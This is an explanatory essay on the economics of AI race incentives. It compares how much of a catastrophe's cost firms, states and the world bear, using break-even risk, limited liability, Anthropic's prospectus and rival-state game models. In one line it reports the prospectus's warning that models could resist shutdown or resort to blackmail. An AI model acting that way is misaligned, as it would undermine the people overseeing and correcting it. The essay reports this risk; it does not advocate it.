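# Private developers, states and the cost of an AI catastrophe: how their incentives to race differ

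## What does it mean for firms and states to have different payoffs from the same race?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. There are few of them, largely because of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders in the United States. One Chinese rival is Alibaba. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), its chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful thinking), backed by more than $53bn of investment. The United States produced 64.5% of the 2024 models that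 the research organisation Epoch AI counts as notable, and China produced 24.2%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Governments race too, although companies do most of the training. A government takes part through what it funds, permits and chooses not to restrain, and the most important governments in the race are those of the United States and China. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, and that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow it down if it thinks other countries are not adopting them.

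Racing means developing or deploying AI faster than one would without rivals, and less safely as a result. A company that would have released the same model on the same day without rivals is not racing, however fast it works.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known formal model of such a race in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes it. Each competitor picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, and the fastest competitor gets the technology first. So everyone has a reason to cut safety a little, and each cut gives the others a reason to cut as well. *To regulate or not* (2019), which considers both private and public competitors, expresses this temptation as a ratio. A developer who follows safety procedures needs W rounds of work to finish, and one who skips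 them needs only W/s. If W is 100 and s is 2, the careless developer finishes when the careful one is halfway through.

Competition does not automatically become a race to the bottom. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith points to pharmaceuticals, where arriving first also brings an advantage but safety has not collapsed, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market pressure maintain minimum safety standards. The kind of competition AI will produce is an empirical question.

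A payoff is what a given outcome is worth to a given player. In game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, theorists list the players, their options and each player's payoff from every combination of choices, then look for combinations in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice. In the game that Roussel and colleagues build, two states each choose to race or to pause, and each can end up with a safe win, a safe loss (the rival arrives first and there is no catastrophe) or a catastrophe. If two companies replace the two states, the possible outcomes stay the same but their payoffs change. A company that suffers a safe loss has lost customers and perhaps its investors' money, while a state may have to live under a rival's military superiority.

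The prize is what an actor gains by advancing or by arriving first. A firm gains profit, while a state gains income, security and power. A catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death or national ruin, up to human extinction. Its scale affects who is harmed. Extinction would harm every actor, but the ruin of one country could leave a distant rival nearly unharmed.

### Costs that fall on someone else

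An externality is a cost or benefit of an actor's choice that falls on others, so the actor does not factor it in. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites one of his examples, factory smoke.

Suppose a filter would cost a factory's owner $100,000 a year and prevent smoke that does $500,000 of damage a year in laundry, repainting and doctors' bills, nearly all of it to other people. An owner who counts only his own money will not buy the filter, even though everyone taken together would be $400,000 a year better off with it. He may make this choice knowing exactly how much damage the smoke does.

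Suppose the factory is near a border and the wind blows outwards, so that $80,000 of the damage falls at home and $420,000 abroad. A national government that counts only harm to its own citizens would also not require the filter, because the filter costs $100,000 and the harm at home is only $80,000. Only someone who counted the harm in both countries would order it.

The costs and benefits of AI development can be counted at the same three levels. A firm counts those that reach its shareholders, a state counts those that affect its own people and its own power, and the world's total includes all of them. There is an externality at both the firm and state levels, because a firm ignores costs to people who hold none of its shares and a state ignores most costs to foreigners. Moving a decision from the firm to the state should shrink the externality, but does not eliminate it.

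For firms, Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among AI externalities because developers capture the gains from frontier work while the risk spreads across society and future generations, and that risk isn't priced into decisions to scale up or release a model. They add that even if no catastrophe occurs, society bears some of the harm through fear and its response to that fear. For states, Bengio and colleagues note that an AI system can do harm in a country other than the one that built it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the starkest version. If two players race and each would lose D in a catastrophe, the total loss is 2D, so a player who counts all of its own loss still counts only half of the total.

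Firms also bear some of the losses from a disaster. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company an estimated $20bn directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A large enough AI disaster would also kill the people who decided to risk it, and their families. Carbon emissions are therefore an imperfect comparison, because the harm to an emitter personally is small and comes late. Carlsmith argues that even someone with everything to lose can still find a single decision to deploy tolerable, because it may add very little to the total danger, but that many such decisions by many actors add up.

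What varies, then, is the internalised share: the fraction of a catastrophe's total cost that the actor deciding on the risk would itself bear.

### Break-even risk

A little algebra turns these accounts into a level of risk. Let p be the probability that going ahead ends in catastrophe. Let G be what the actor gains if it does not, and L what the actor loses if it does. Count standing still as zero. The expected value of going ahead, meaning the average of the two outcomes with each one weighted by its probability, is then (1 − p)G − pL. Going ahead pays if

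(1 − p)G > pL

Adding pG to both sides gives G > p(G + L), and dividing by (G + L) gives the point at which the actor should stop:

p* = G / (G + L)

This is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead has an expected value of zero for that actor. At any lower probability, the expected value is positive. G and L are the actor's own gain and loss, so actors facing the same p can have very different break-even risks.

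The figures in the following table are invented, and chosen to divide easily. The catastrophe is one that ruins every country.

| Whose account | Gain | Loss | Break-even risk | Expected value if p is 1% | Expected value if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $1tn | $1tn | 50% | +$0.98tn | +$0.8tn |
| State | $20tn | $980tn | 2% | +$10tn | −$80tn |
| World | $40tn | $9,960tn | 0.4% | −$60tn | −$960tn |

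In each column of the table, all three hold the same belief about the danger, p, and only their payoffs differ. At 10%, the firm wants to go ahead and its government has good reason to stop it, which is the conflict people usually have in mind when they call for regulation. At 1%, the firm and the state both want to go ahead, so a government that took over the firm would make the same choice, even though the expected loss to the world as a whole is $60tn.

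Carlsmith likewise separates decision-makers' beliefs about whether a system is safe from the costs and benefits they treat as relevant. The distinction matters in practice because much of the argument about AI risk is about p. Convincing the state that the risk is 10% instead of 1% would change its decision, but convincing this firm would not.

An actor that bears a small share of the losses isn't necessarily reckless, because the formula depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. An actor that took a tenth of the world's gains and bore a tenth of its losses would stop at exactly the point that is best for the world. The firm in the example takes 2.5% of the gains and bears about 0.01% of the losses. The state takes half of the gains and bears about a tenth of the losses, which is much more balanced but still uneven.

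A worse catastrophe doesn't make the firm more careful either. If the world's loss were ten times larger, the world's break-even risk would drop to about 0.04%, but the firm's would stay at 50%. This is because the firm already stood to lose everything it owned, and limited liability protects its shareholders from losing more than they invested.

Amodei (2026) is surely right, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the risk p is not fixed but depends on how people build and govern AI systems. The formula can accommodate this, since safety work can bring p below the break-even risk. But the payoffs also determine how much safety work is worth buying. Cutting p from 5% to 1% is worth 4% of (G + L), which comes to $80bn for the firm, $40tn for the state and $400tn for the world. The firm would pay for a good deal of safety, but it would turn down any measure that cost it $100bn, including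 measures that the world should want at a thousand times the price.

### Rivals, and the price of a life

The formula treats the actor as alone. Standing still is worth zero only if nobody else goes ahead. If a rival will run the same risk regardless, an actor that stops gives up the prize and may suffer the catastrophe anyway. Roussel and colleagues set the risk from racing at 15%, based on surveys of researchers. At that risk, going ahead is no longer worthwhile for a lone actor once the loss exceeds about 5.7 times the gain. In their model, however, each state has two such thresholds, one for when its rival pauses and one for when its rival races, and both depend on the size of the leader's advantage. Tan goes further and derives a race in which a ruin that both sides would share does not affect the decision about when to deploy, however large the ruin is.

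The other assumption is that someone can put a price on lives. Tan represents ruin as "monetized disutility", a sum of money that stands for how bad it would be. Transport departments do something similar when they decide whether a crash barrier is worth its cost, but they are pricing small risks to a few people in a society that carries on afterwards. Such a price may not mean anything when multiplied up to everyone. If the loss has no upper limit, break-even risk falls to zero, and no risk is acceptable under the formula, whatever the benefits. If the loss includes everyone who would otherwise have lived in future, as Carlsmith suggests society's account might, the world's 0.4% becomes far smaller. The percentages in the table therefore deserve very little weight.

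The ordering, in which the firm is most willing to gamble and the world least, is more robust, but it depends on how much the state values the prize. If a government valued supremacy over its rivals at $980tn, instead of valuing the whole prize at $20tn, its break-even risk would be 50%, the same as the firm's.

That possibility matters because the arithmetic, with its supposed ceilings of 50% for firms and 2% for states, makes states look like the more cautious party, and the United States in 2026 did not fit that pattern. In September, Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

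Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. "Overblown" is a claim about p, and if the government believes that p is close to zero, its payoffs hardly matter. "Self-serving" is a claim about G, since a slowdown might benefit the firms that are already ahead. Neither charge addresses the rival abroad, which a lone-actor formula cannot express. Trump opposes a slowdown because of competition with China. Amodei cites much the same danger, that authoritarian states might build AI first, as a reason to rule out a full stop, but he still asks for a slower pace.

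## How much of the gains and of the losses falls on a frontier developer?

The firm in that table, with $1tn to gain and $1tn to lose, is hypothetical. Anthropic has offered a real example since November 2026, when it sold shares to the public. It was the first major frontier developer to do so, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Before a company can list its shares in the United States, it must file a prospectus describing its finances and the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it a week later.

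The prospectus has a lot of information about what a developer could lose. An older finding about innovators in general is a useful starting point for the gains.

### What an innovator keeps

When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can keep the saving until competitors force its price down and the saving passes to customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus used data on the US economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate the share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps, which economists call appropriability. He put the initial share at about 7% and judged that the extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as others catch up. Over the whole life of an innovation, that leaves the innovator with about 2.2% of its value to society.

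A simplified calculation shows how 7% can become 2.2%. Suppose an innovation is worth $1 a year to society forever, and money a year from now is worth 9% less than money today. The total benefit is then worth 1/0.09, or about $11.11, today. The innovator receives 7 cents in the first year, and this amount shrinks by 20% a year, so the innovator's income is worth 0.07/(0.09 + 0.20), or about 24 cents, which is 2.2% of the total. With a discount rate of 4% instead of 9%, the share would be about 1.2%.

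So the exact figure is uncertain. It is also an average over half a century of mostly ordinary improvements, many of them easy to copy, and it leaves out harms such as pollution that producers don't pay for. A developer might keep far more than 2.2% if its system could do most office work and nobody else could match it, or less if it had to compete with free models.

Anthropic's results so far look more like the second case. It told investors that its revenue for July to September 2026 was $17.0bn, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. Customers presumably got at least that much value, or they would not have paid. But the company made an operating loss of $567m (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0bn of computing capacity rented at short notice and $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a donation-matching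 scheme. Computing and infrastructure made up more than half of its operating costs over the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, so much of what customers paid went on to cloud companies and chipmakers.

Investors are betting that Anthropic will keep much more in future. They paid $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5tn including stock options and similar securities, and about $1.1tn without them. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*. On 27 November the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold some of his shares for between $90 and $92 each, according to his *Form 4*. That price values the company at roughly $1.6tn, including options and similar securities. Revenue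 was running at $81bn a year by the end of October, which the company calculates by multiplying up its most recent usage fees and subscriptions.

Figures for its rivals are harder to compare. Elon Musk's SpaceX was valued at $1.77tn when it listed in June, but that figure covers its rocket business as well as its AI. OpenAI has not listed, so it has no prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. Altman said the company had delayed its share sale to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

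A firm that keeps 2.2% of the benefits of its AI ignores nearly 98% of the good it does, which complicates the usual complaint that AI companies ignore the harm they might do to everyone else. Suppose a new model would bring society $100bn in benefits, of which its developer would keep $2.2bn, but has a 5% chance of causing $50bn of damage that the developer could and would pay for in full. The expected damage is $2.5bn, which is more than the developer would gain, so it would not release the model. Society would miss out on an expected net benefit of $97.5bn.

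Without further assumptions, nobody can tell whether the market pushes AI too fast or too slowly. Anyone who thinks it pushes too fast has to explain why the benefits developers ignore don't cancel out the harms they ignore. Two good explanations are that a developer can profit at a rival's expense and that its losses are capped.

### Profit at a rival's expense

Economists call the first of these "business stealing". When a customer switches to a slightly better developer, the new developer gains the whole profit on that customer, the old one loses about as much, and society gains only the slight improvement.

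Suppose two developers plan to release equally good models on 1 June, and one of them could release on 1 May by skipping a month of tests. Customers would get the model a month sooner, which would be worth $3bn to society, and the developer would keep $0.2bn of that. It would also earn $5bn in profit from contracts that would otherwise have gone to its rival. Skipping the tests adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $400bn of damage, an expected cost of $4bn.

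| | Early release | Contracts won from the rival | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, if it pays for all damage | +$0.2bn | +$5bn | −$4bn | +$1.2bn |
| Society | +$3bn | 0 | −$4bn | −$1bn |

Releasing early is in the developer's interest, even though society would be better off if it waited. This is true even though the developer in the example can pay for all the damage and expects to have to. If the rival reasons the same way, both will release in May, neither will win the other's contracts, and society will have two untested models.

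Anthropic's sales give some idea of how much a temporary lead matters. Its revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers liking several Anthropic models less than OpenAI's Astra, and expects sales to pick up now that Anthropic has a stronger model. This is one observer's interpretation, and he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that delaying or withholding a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships.

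Shared ownership slightly weakens the incentive to take profit from a rival. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns nearly 10% of Anthropic, and Amazon owns close to 11%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*. If Google takes a dollar of profit from Anthropic, Alphabet's shareholders lose about ten cents through that stake, but they still gain about ninety cents overall.

There is evidence on the other side, at least for research in general. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen studied US companies between 1981 and 2001. They found that the benefit to others of the knowledge that leaks from a company's research outweighs the harm from the business it takes from rivals, so research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that pays for it. That is a reason to want more research,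 but it doesn't settle how long a developer should test a finished model before selling it. A society could easily have too little AI research while its companies release each model too early.

### The most a company can lose

Limited liability caps shareholders' losses. The law treats a company as separate from its owners, so if a court orders the company to pay damages, it can take the company's assets but not the shareholders' personal assets. Someone who holds $10,000 of Anthropic shares can lose at most $10,000 on them, however much damage Anthropic's models cause.

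A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award against it. It will treat any harm larger than its assets as if the harm only equalled them. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a party takes too little care, engages in too much of the dangerous activity and has less reason to buy insurance, even if the courts work perfectly.

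If a firm is worth W and causes harm H, it loses at most W. Its internalised share is therefore

min(W, H) / H

where min(W, H) means the smaller of the two. Take W as $1.5tn, Anthropic's value at its listing. Suppose someone uses one of its models to start an epidemic that kills a million people, and count each death as a loss of $10m, which is roughly the sort of figure that US government agencies use. Then H is $10tn, and the internalised share is 1.5/10, or 15%. A safety measure that cut the probability of this epidemic by one percentage point would be worth $100bn to society but only $15bn to Anthropic's shareholders. If it cost $20bn, a board that looked only at shareholders' money would turn it down.

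The same ceiling affects which dangers a company worries about. A 50% chance of doing $200bn of damage and a 1% chance of the $10tn epidemic each have an expected cost to society of $100bn, but Anthropic's shareholders would expect to lose $100bn from the first and $15bn from the second. A developer in this position has good reason to fix the frequent, moderate failures that it will have to pay for, and much less reason to spend money on rare, enormous ones.

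Still, if Anthropic bore 15% of the losses from this epidemic and kept only Nordhaus's 2.2% of the benefits, it would be more cautious about the epidemic than society would want. It would be less cautious than society would want only for harms above about $68tn, somewhat more than half of annual world output, because the share of the losses it bears falls as the harm grows. For smaller harms, the case that developers are too hasty depends on business stealing, or on AI companies keeping far more than 2.2% of the benefits. Anthropic's value of $1.5tn suggests that investors expect AI companies to keep quite a lot.

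The 15% is also what shareholders would lose. Victims would receive much less, because most of a company's market value comes from expected future profits, which would vanish after a disaster. Anthropic had $95.6bn in cash and $36.3bn in short-term investments at the end of September, according to CNN Chile. It then raised $91.6bn from the public and about $26.0bn from a group of chip and technology companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these sums come to about $250bn, which would cover 2.5% of the harm from the epidemic if nobody else had a claim on the money.

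### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus runs to 335 pages, 93 of which list risks. The equivalent for SpaceX is 38 pages out of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. Anthropic also conceded that its models may develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

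Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could do so much harm that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the passage and adds that insurers are already writing broad AI exclusions into ordinary policies while starting to sell separate AI cover.

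According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5bn copyright settlement. The losses from a catastrophe could be far larger. Sellers also notes that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without an upper limit. In practice, the company can't pay more than it has.

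Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since investors who lose money may sue over one left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. thezvi, by contrast, thinks the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what it would be willing to pay for safety. The prospectus is much better evidence that the company doesn't expect to be able to pay for a catastrophe, because that admission does nothing to help sell shares.

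A prospectus also describes harm only in terms of its effect on shareholders. This one lists liability, regulatory costs and lost customer trust as consequences of a severe incident. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. This is another cost that a careless company would partly impose on others, since careful competitors could lose money through accidents they did nothing to cause.

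### Why fixed commitments make a pause more expensive

Training and running AI models takes enormous computing capacity, which developers book years ahead. Anthropic's amended prospectus puts its commitments at about $895.4bn. This total includes deals made after 30 September 2026, the date news reports often give for it, because the wording Rijo quotes covers contracts signed "as of and after" that date. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that only about $320bn appears in the company's table of contractual obligations, and that the total excludes a further $150bn to $175bn that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed amount.

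The payments run until 2045. About $69.8bn is due within twelve months of the end of September and $447.5bn by the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile.

Anthropic owes the money whether or not it trains its next model, so it can't save that money by pausing, and this makes a pause more expensive. Suppose a month of training uses $3bn of computing and should bring in an extra $4bn later. A developer that rents its computers by the month gives up $4bn if it pauses but saves $3bn, so the pause costs it $1bn. A developer that has already committed to pay for the computers saves nothing, so its pause costs the full $4bn.

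A developer can recover some of this cost by using its training computers to serve customers. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and moves capacity to wherever it is most productive, so they don't have to sit idle when a training run stops. If customers would pay $2.5bn for that month of capacity, the cost of the pause falls to $1.5bn. If the pause also stopped the company from selling access to its models, it couldn't offset the cost this way.

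The other danger is running out of money. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, and the company warned that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The commitments up to the end of 2030 average about $105bn a year, more than the whole company's revenue of $81bn a year at the end of October. With some $250bn in the bank, it could withstand flat revenue for a few years, though it would spend most of what it has raised. A long fall in revenue could exhaust its cash.

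A short pause is clearly affordable, since the same $250bn is more than three times the coming year's commitments. Anthropic went on to show this by delaying the training of its next model within two weeks of its listing (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). Because of fixed commitments, a delay costs more the longer it lasts, and the cost is greatest for a pause that lasts until somebody has solved a difficult safety problem.

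The commitments also reduce what would be left for victims. If Anthropic went bankrupt after a disaster, injured people would generally have to share its remaining assets with its other unsecured creditors, which could include cloud companies with claims for tens of billions of dollars.

### Would the executives not die too?

This arithmetic seems to fail in the worst case. If AI killed everyone, it would kill Anthropic's directors, employees and shareholders, along with their children, and limited liability wouldn't protect them. On this view, a developer already has all the reason it needs to avoid extinction, and the judgment-proof problem applies only to disasters that leave the company's owners alive.

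The objection is partly right. Fear of death is a much stronger deterrent than fear of losing an investment, and a realistic model of a chief executive should include both. But it deters shareholders far less. An investor who fears extinction gains no safety by selling a few shares, because someone else will buy them and the company will carry on as before. The danger also gives investors little reason to prefer another company's shares. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The same is true of every other investment, so the share price can't be expected to deter the company from taking this risk.

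The decision-makers' own deaths would be a tiny part of the total. More than eight billion people are alive, so an executive who cares only about himself and a hundred friends and relatives counts about one eighty-millionth of the lives at stake, and none of the people who would have lived later.

That small share matters more because the people in charge gain far more than others do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary person values her life at 100 and getting advanced AI a year sooner at 0.1. She would accept about a 0.1% risk of death for it. A founder also values his life at 100, but being first is worth 5 to him in money, fame and influence, so he would accept about 4.8%. Even though he fully counts his own death, he would impose a risk on her nearly fifty times larger than the one she would choose.

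Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each had an estimated fortune of $19.8bn at the listing price, according to Financial Express. An extra billion probably means little to someone who already has nineteen, so money is a weaker motive for the founders than these figures suggest. Some founders may also hope that AI will cure diseases that would otherwise kill them, which would give them another reason to hurry.

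Fear of death also deters only people who think they are in danger. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. When people who believe the risk is high leave or never join, people who believe it is lower make the decisions.

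Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described a general version of this in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose five equally well-informed founders put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 3%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and each would go ahead if his estimate were 2% or lower. Only the founder with the 1% estimate goes ahead, although the average estimate is 12.8%. None of the five is selfish or careless with his own life, but in a race one founder who is more optimistic than the others can be enough to expose everyone to the risk.

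Finally, some founders want influence more than profit. Anthropic's founders wrote to investors that they had started the company largely to help the world realise AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. If they mean it, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, they care about many losses besides their own. But a founder who believes his rivals are less careful than he is, as they may believe about him, will see falling behind as a danger to the world, and the more he cares about the world, the stronger his reason to stay ahead.

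### What public-benefit status and the Trust change

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that Delaware law allows to pursue a stated purpose alongside profit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

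This legal duty matters most when safety and profit conflict. A board that gives up a year's lead to test a model properly can cite the duty in its defence, and shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit over the lost profit. In principle, the duty could also greatly increase the losses a board takes into account. In the $10tn epidemic, everyone other than the shareholders loses $8.5tn. A board that gave those losses a tenth of the weight it gives to its shareholders' money would count an extra $850bn in losses, more than half the company's value.

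But the same board would also have to weigh the benefits to other people. If it believed that its next model would speed up the search for new medicines, its public purpose would be a reason to release the model sooner. The duty brings the board closer to weighing the benefits and the danger for everyone, which makes it more cautious only if it believes that the danger outweighs the benefits.

The law gives directors wide freedom to decide how much weight to give each interest. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. People whom an accident might harm cannot, though they could still sue for their injuries.

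Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company and to know about subjects such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They hold a special class of shares that pays nothing but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. Unlike shareholders at an ordinary company, the people who choose most of the directors do not gain when the share price rises.

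The founders also hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. This share pays nothing either. Outside investors could not outvote the founders, whether they chose to delay or to hurry. thezvi reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees side with them, and thinks the Trust looks sound for governing a company but not built to judge AI safety. Nobody outside the company has yet seen the Trust block a release that the founders wanted.

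Neither arrangement changes what Anthropic can pay. The same amount of harm would still exhaust its assets, and it would still have to pay its suppliers on the agreed dates. The arrangements also don't bind OpenAI, Google or any other competitor that would take the customers Anthropic lost by waiting, which helps to explain why Anthropic wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

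## How do states weigh the same gains and losses?

Competing companies would struggle to arrange an industry-wide slowdown by themselves, so whether one happens depends largely on governments, which weigh their own gains and losses.

A government counts its citizens' deaths as a loss. The epidemic from the previous section kills a million people and does $10tn of harm. Anthropic's shareholders can lose at most $1.5tn, but if all the dead are American, the US government has reason to count the full $10tn. It would also lose the taxes those people would have paid, and it would have to keep order in a frightened country.

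If the deaths were spread evenly around the world, however, only about 4% would be American. The United States would then count about 40,000 deaths, valued at $0.4tn, plus whatever the company's collapse cost American shareholders and taxpayers. A state's incentive to prevent a catastrophe, compared with a firm's, therefore depends on where the victims live.

A state also counts more of the benefits than a developer does. American governments together collect roughly a quarter of national income in tax. If a new model adds $100bn to national income, they receive about $25bn, and most of the rest goes to citizens whose prosperity they care about. A developer that kept Nordhaus's average share of 2.2% would get $2.2bn. So a state has more reason than a firm both to want useful AI soon and to fear a disaster.

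Concern about public order can make a government less or more willing to race. Mass unemployment caused by AI might bring the government down, while AI surveillance might help it stay in power. A company values military advantage mainly as a source of contracts, but a state may think its survival depends on having that advantage.

### The harm from a rival's victory

The most important item in a state's account may be what happens if another state wins. A simple condition includes it. A state races if

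b + qM > added risk × L

Here b is the state's direct gain from racing, such as extra income and military power. M is the harm it would suffer if a rival won, and q is the chance that the rival wins if the state holds back. The added risk is how much the state's decision to race raises the total probability of catastrophe, and L is what the state would lose in one. The condition assumes that racing rules out the rival's victory. If racing would only cut the chance of that victory from 40% to 30%, q should be 10%.

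The imaginary state in the first section had $980tn to lose. Suppose racing would bring it $5tn and add two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The expected loss is $19.6tn, so without a rival the state should hold back. If a rival has a 30% chance of winning and its victory would do $60tn of harm, the expected benefit of racing rises to $5tn + $18tn, or $23tn. That exceeds the expected loss, so the state races even though AI is no safer.

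Some leaders may think defeat is as bad as ruin, which makes M equal to L. The state will then race whenever q is larger than the added risk, even if it gains nothing else. With q at 30%, it would accept up to 30 extra percentage points of risk. If defeat were only a tenth as bad as ruin, it would accept up to three points.

A state can take larger risks than a firm, even when it would bear far more of the harm from a catastrophe, because it could lose its independence to a rival.

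James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, gives reasons to think that M is smaller than many people fear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most of the economically and militarily useful thinking that people do. Fearon doubts that it would let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect them from networks. He also does not expect a perfect defence against missiles. If he is right, even a country with an enormous lead could not safely invade another nuclear power. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that racing would bring closer.

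His argument reassures Washington and Beijing much more than it does countries without nuclear weapons. It also concerns what AGI could actually do, while leaders act on what they believe it could do. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike is impossible. Sarah Kreps adds that states can count missiles but can't easily see progress in code and data, and that they tend to assume the worst about what they can't see. She concludes that fast, transparent development could be safer than a long period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes developers cut corners. Transparency would help on either view, and it doesn't require faster development.

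The size of the prize also depends on whether a lead would last. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In some of his simulations, the follower copies and invests until it catches up. In others, the leader earns more from its AI, buys more hardware, learns more from using it and pulls further ahead. M is much larger in the second case, because the follower can't recover. But Sytsma leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control, so his results describe the size of the prize but not whether it is worth the risk.

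A state can reduce M instead of racing to avoid it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make itself more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever gets to AGI first. In the example above, preparations that halved M to $30tn would reduce the left side of the condition to $14tn, and the state would no longer race.

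A state could also try to lower q by sabotaging its rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a US–China game. In the first version, each side does best by sabotaging the other, even though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Root finds that adding risks that threaten both sides could create conditions for cooperation.

### A country's share of a global loss

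L covers only the state's own losses. Nobody has measured how much of an AI catastrophe would fall on each country, but economists have made similar calculations for climate change. The social cost of carbon is the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The US government has calculated it for the whole world and for the United States alone.

GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the global damage from emissions in 2020 at $50 a tonne and the domestic damage at $7, in 2018 dollars and at a 3% discount rate. A government that counts only damage at home would therefore ignore 86% of the harm.

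Each country's exact share of a global harm is uncertain. Reason's *The Social Cost of Carbon Calculation Debate* reports that the economist Ted Gayer told Congress the global social cost of carbon was 4 to 14 times the domestic one, which puts the American share between 7% and 25%. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026) estimates China's cost at $0.84 per tonne of carbon out of a global cost of about $7, or 12%, and France's share at about 3%. Smaller countries generally bear less of a global harm, so if more of them joined a race, it would include countries with even less reason to avoid that harm.

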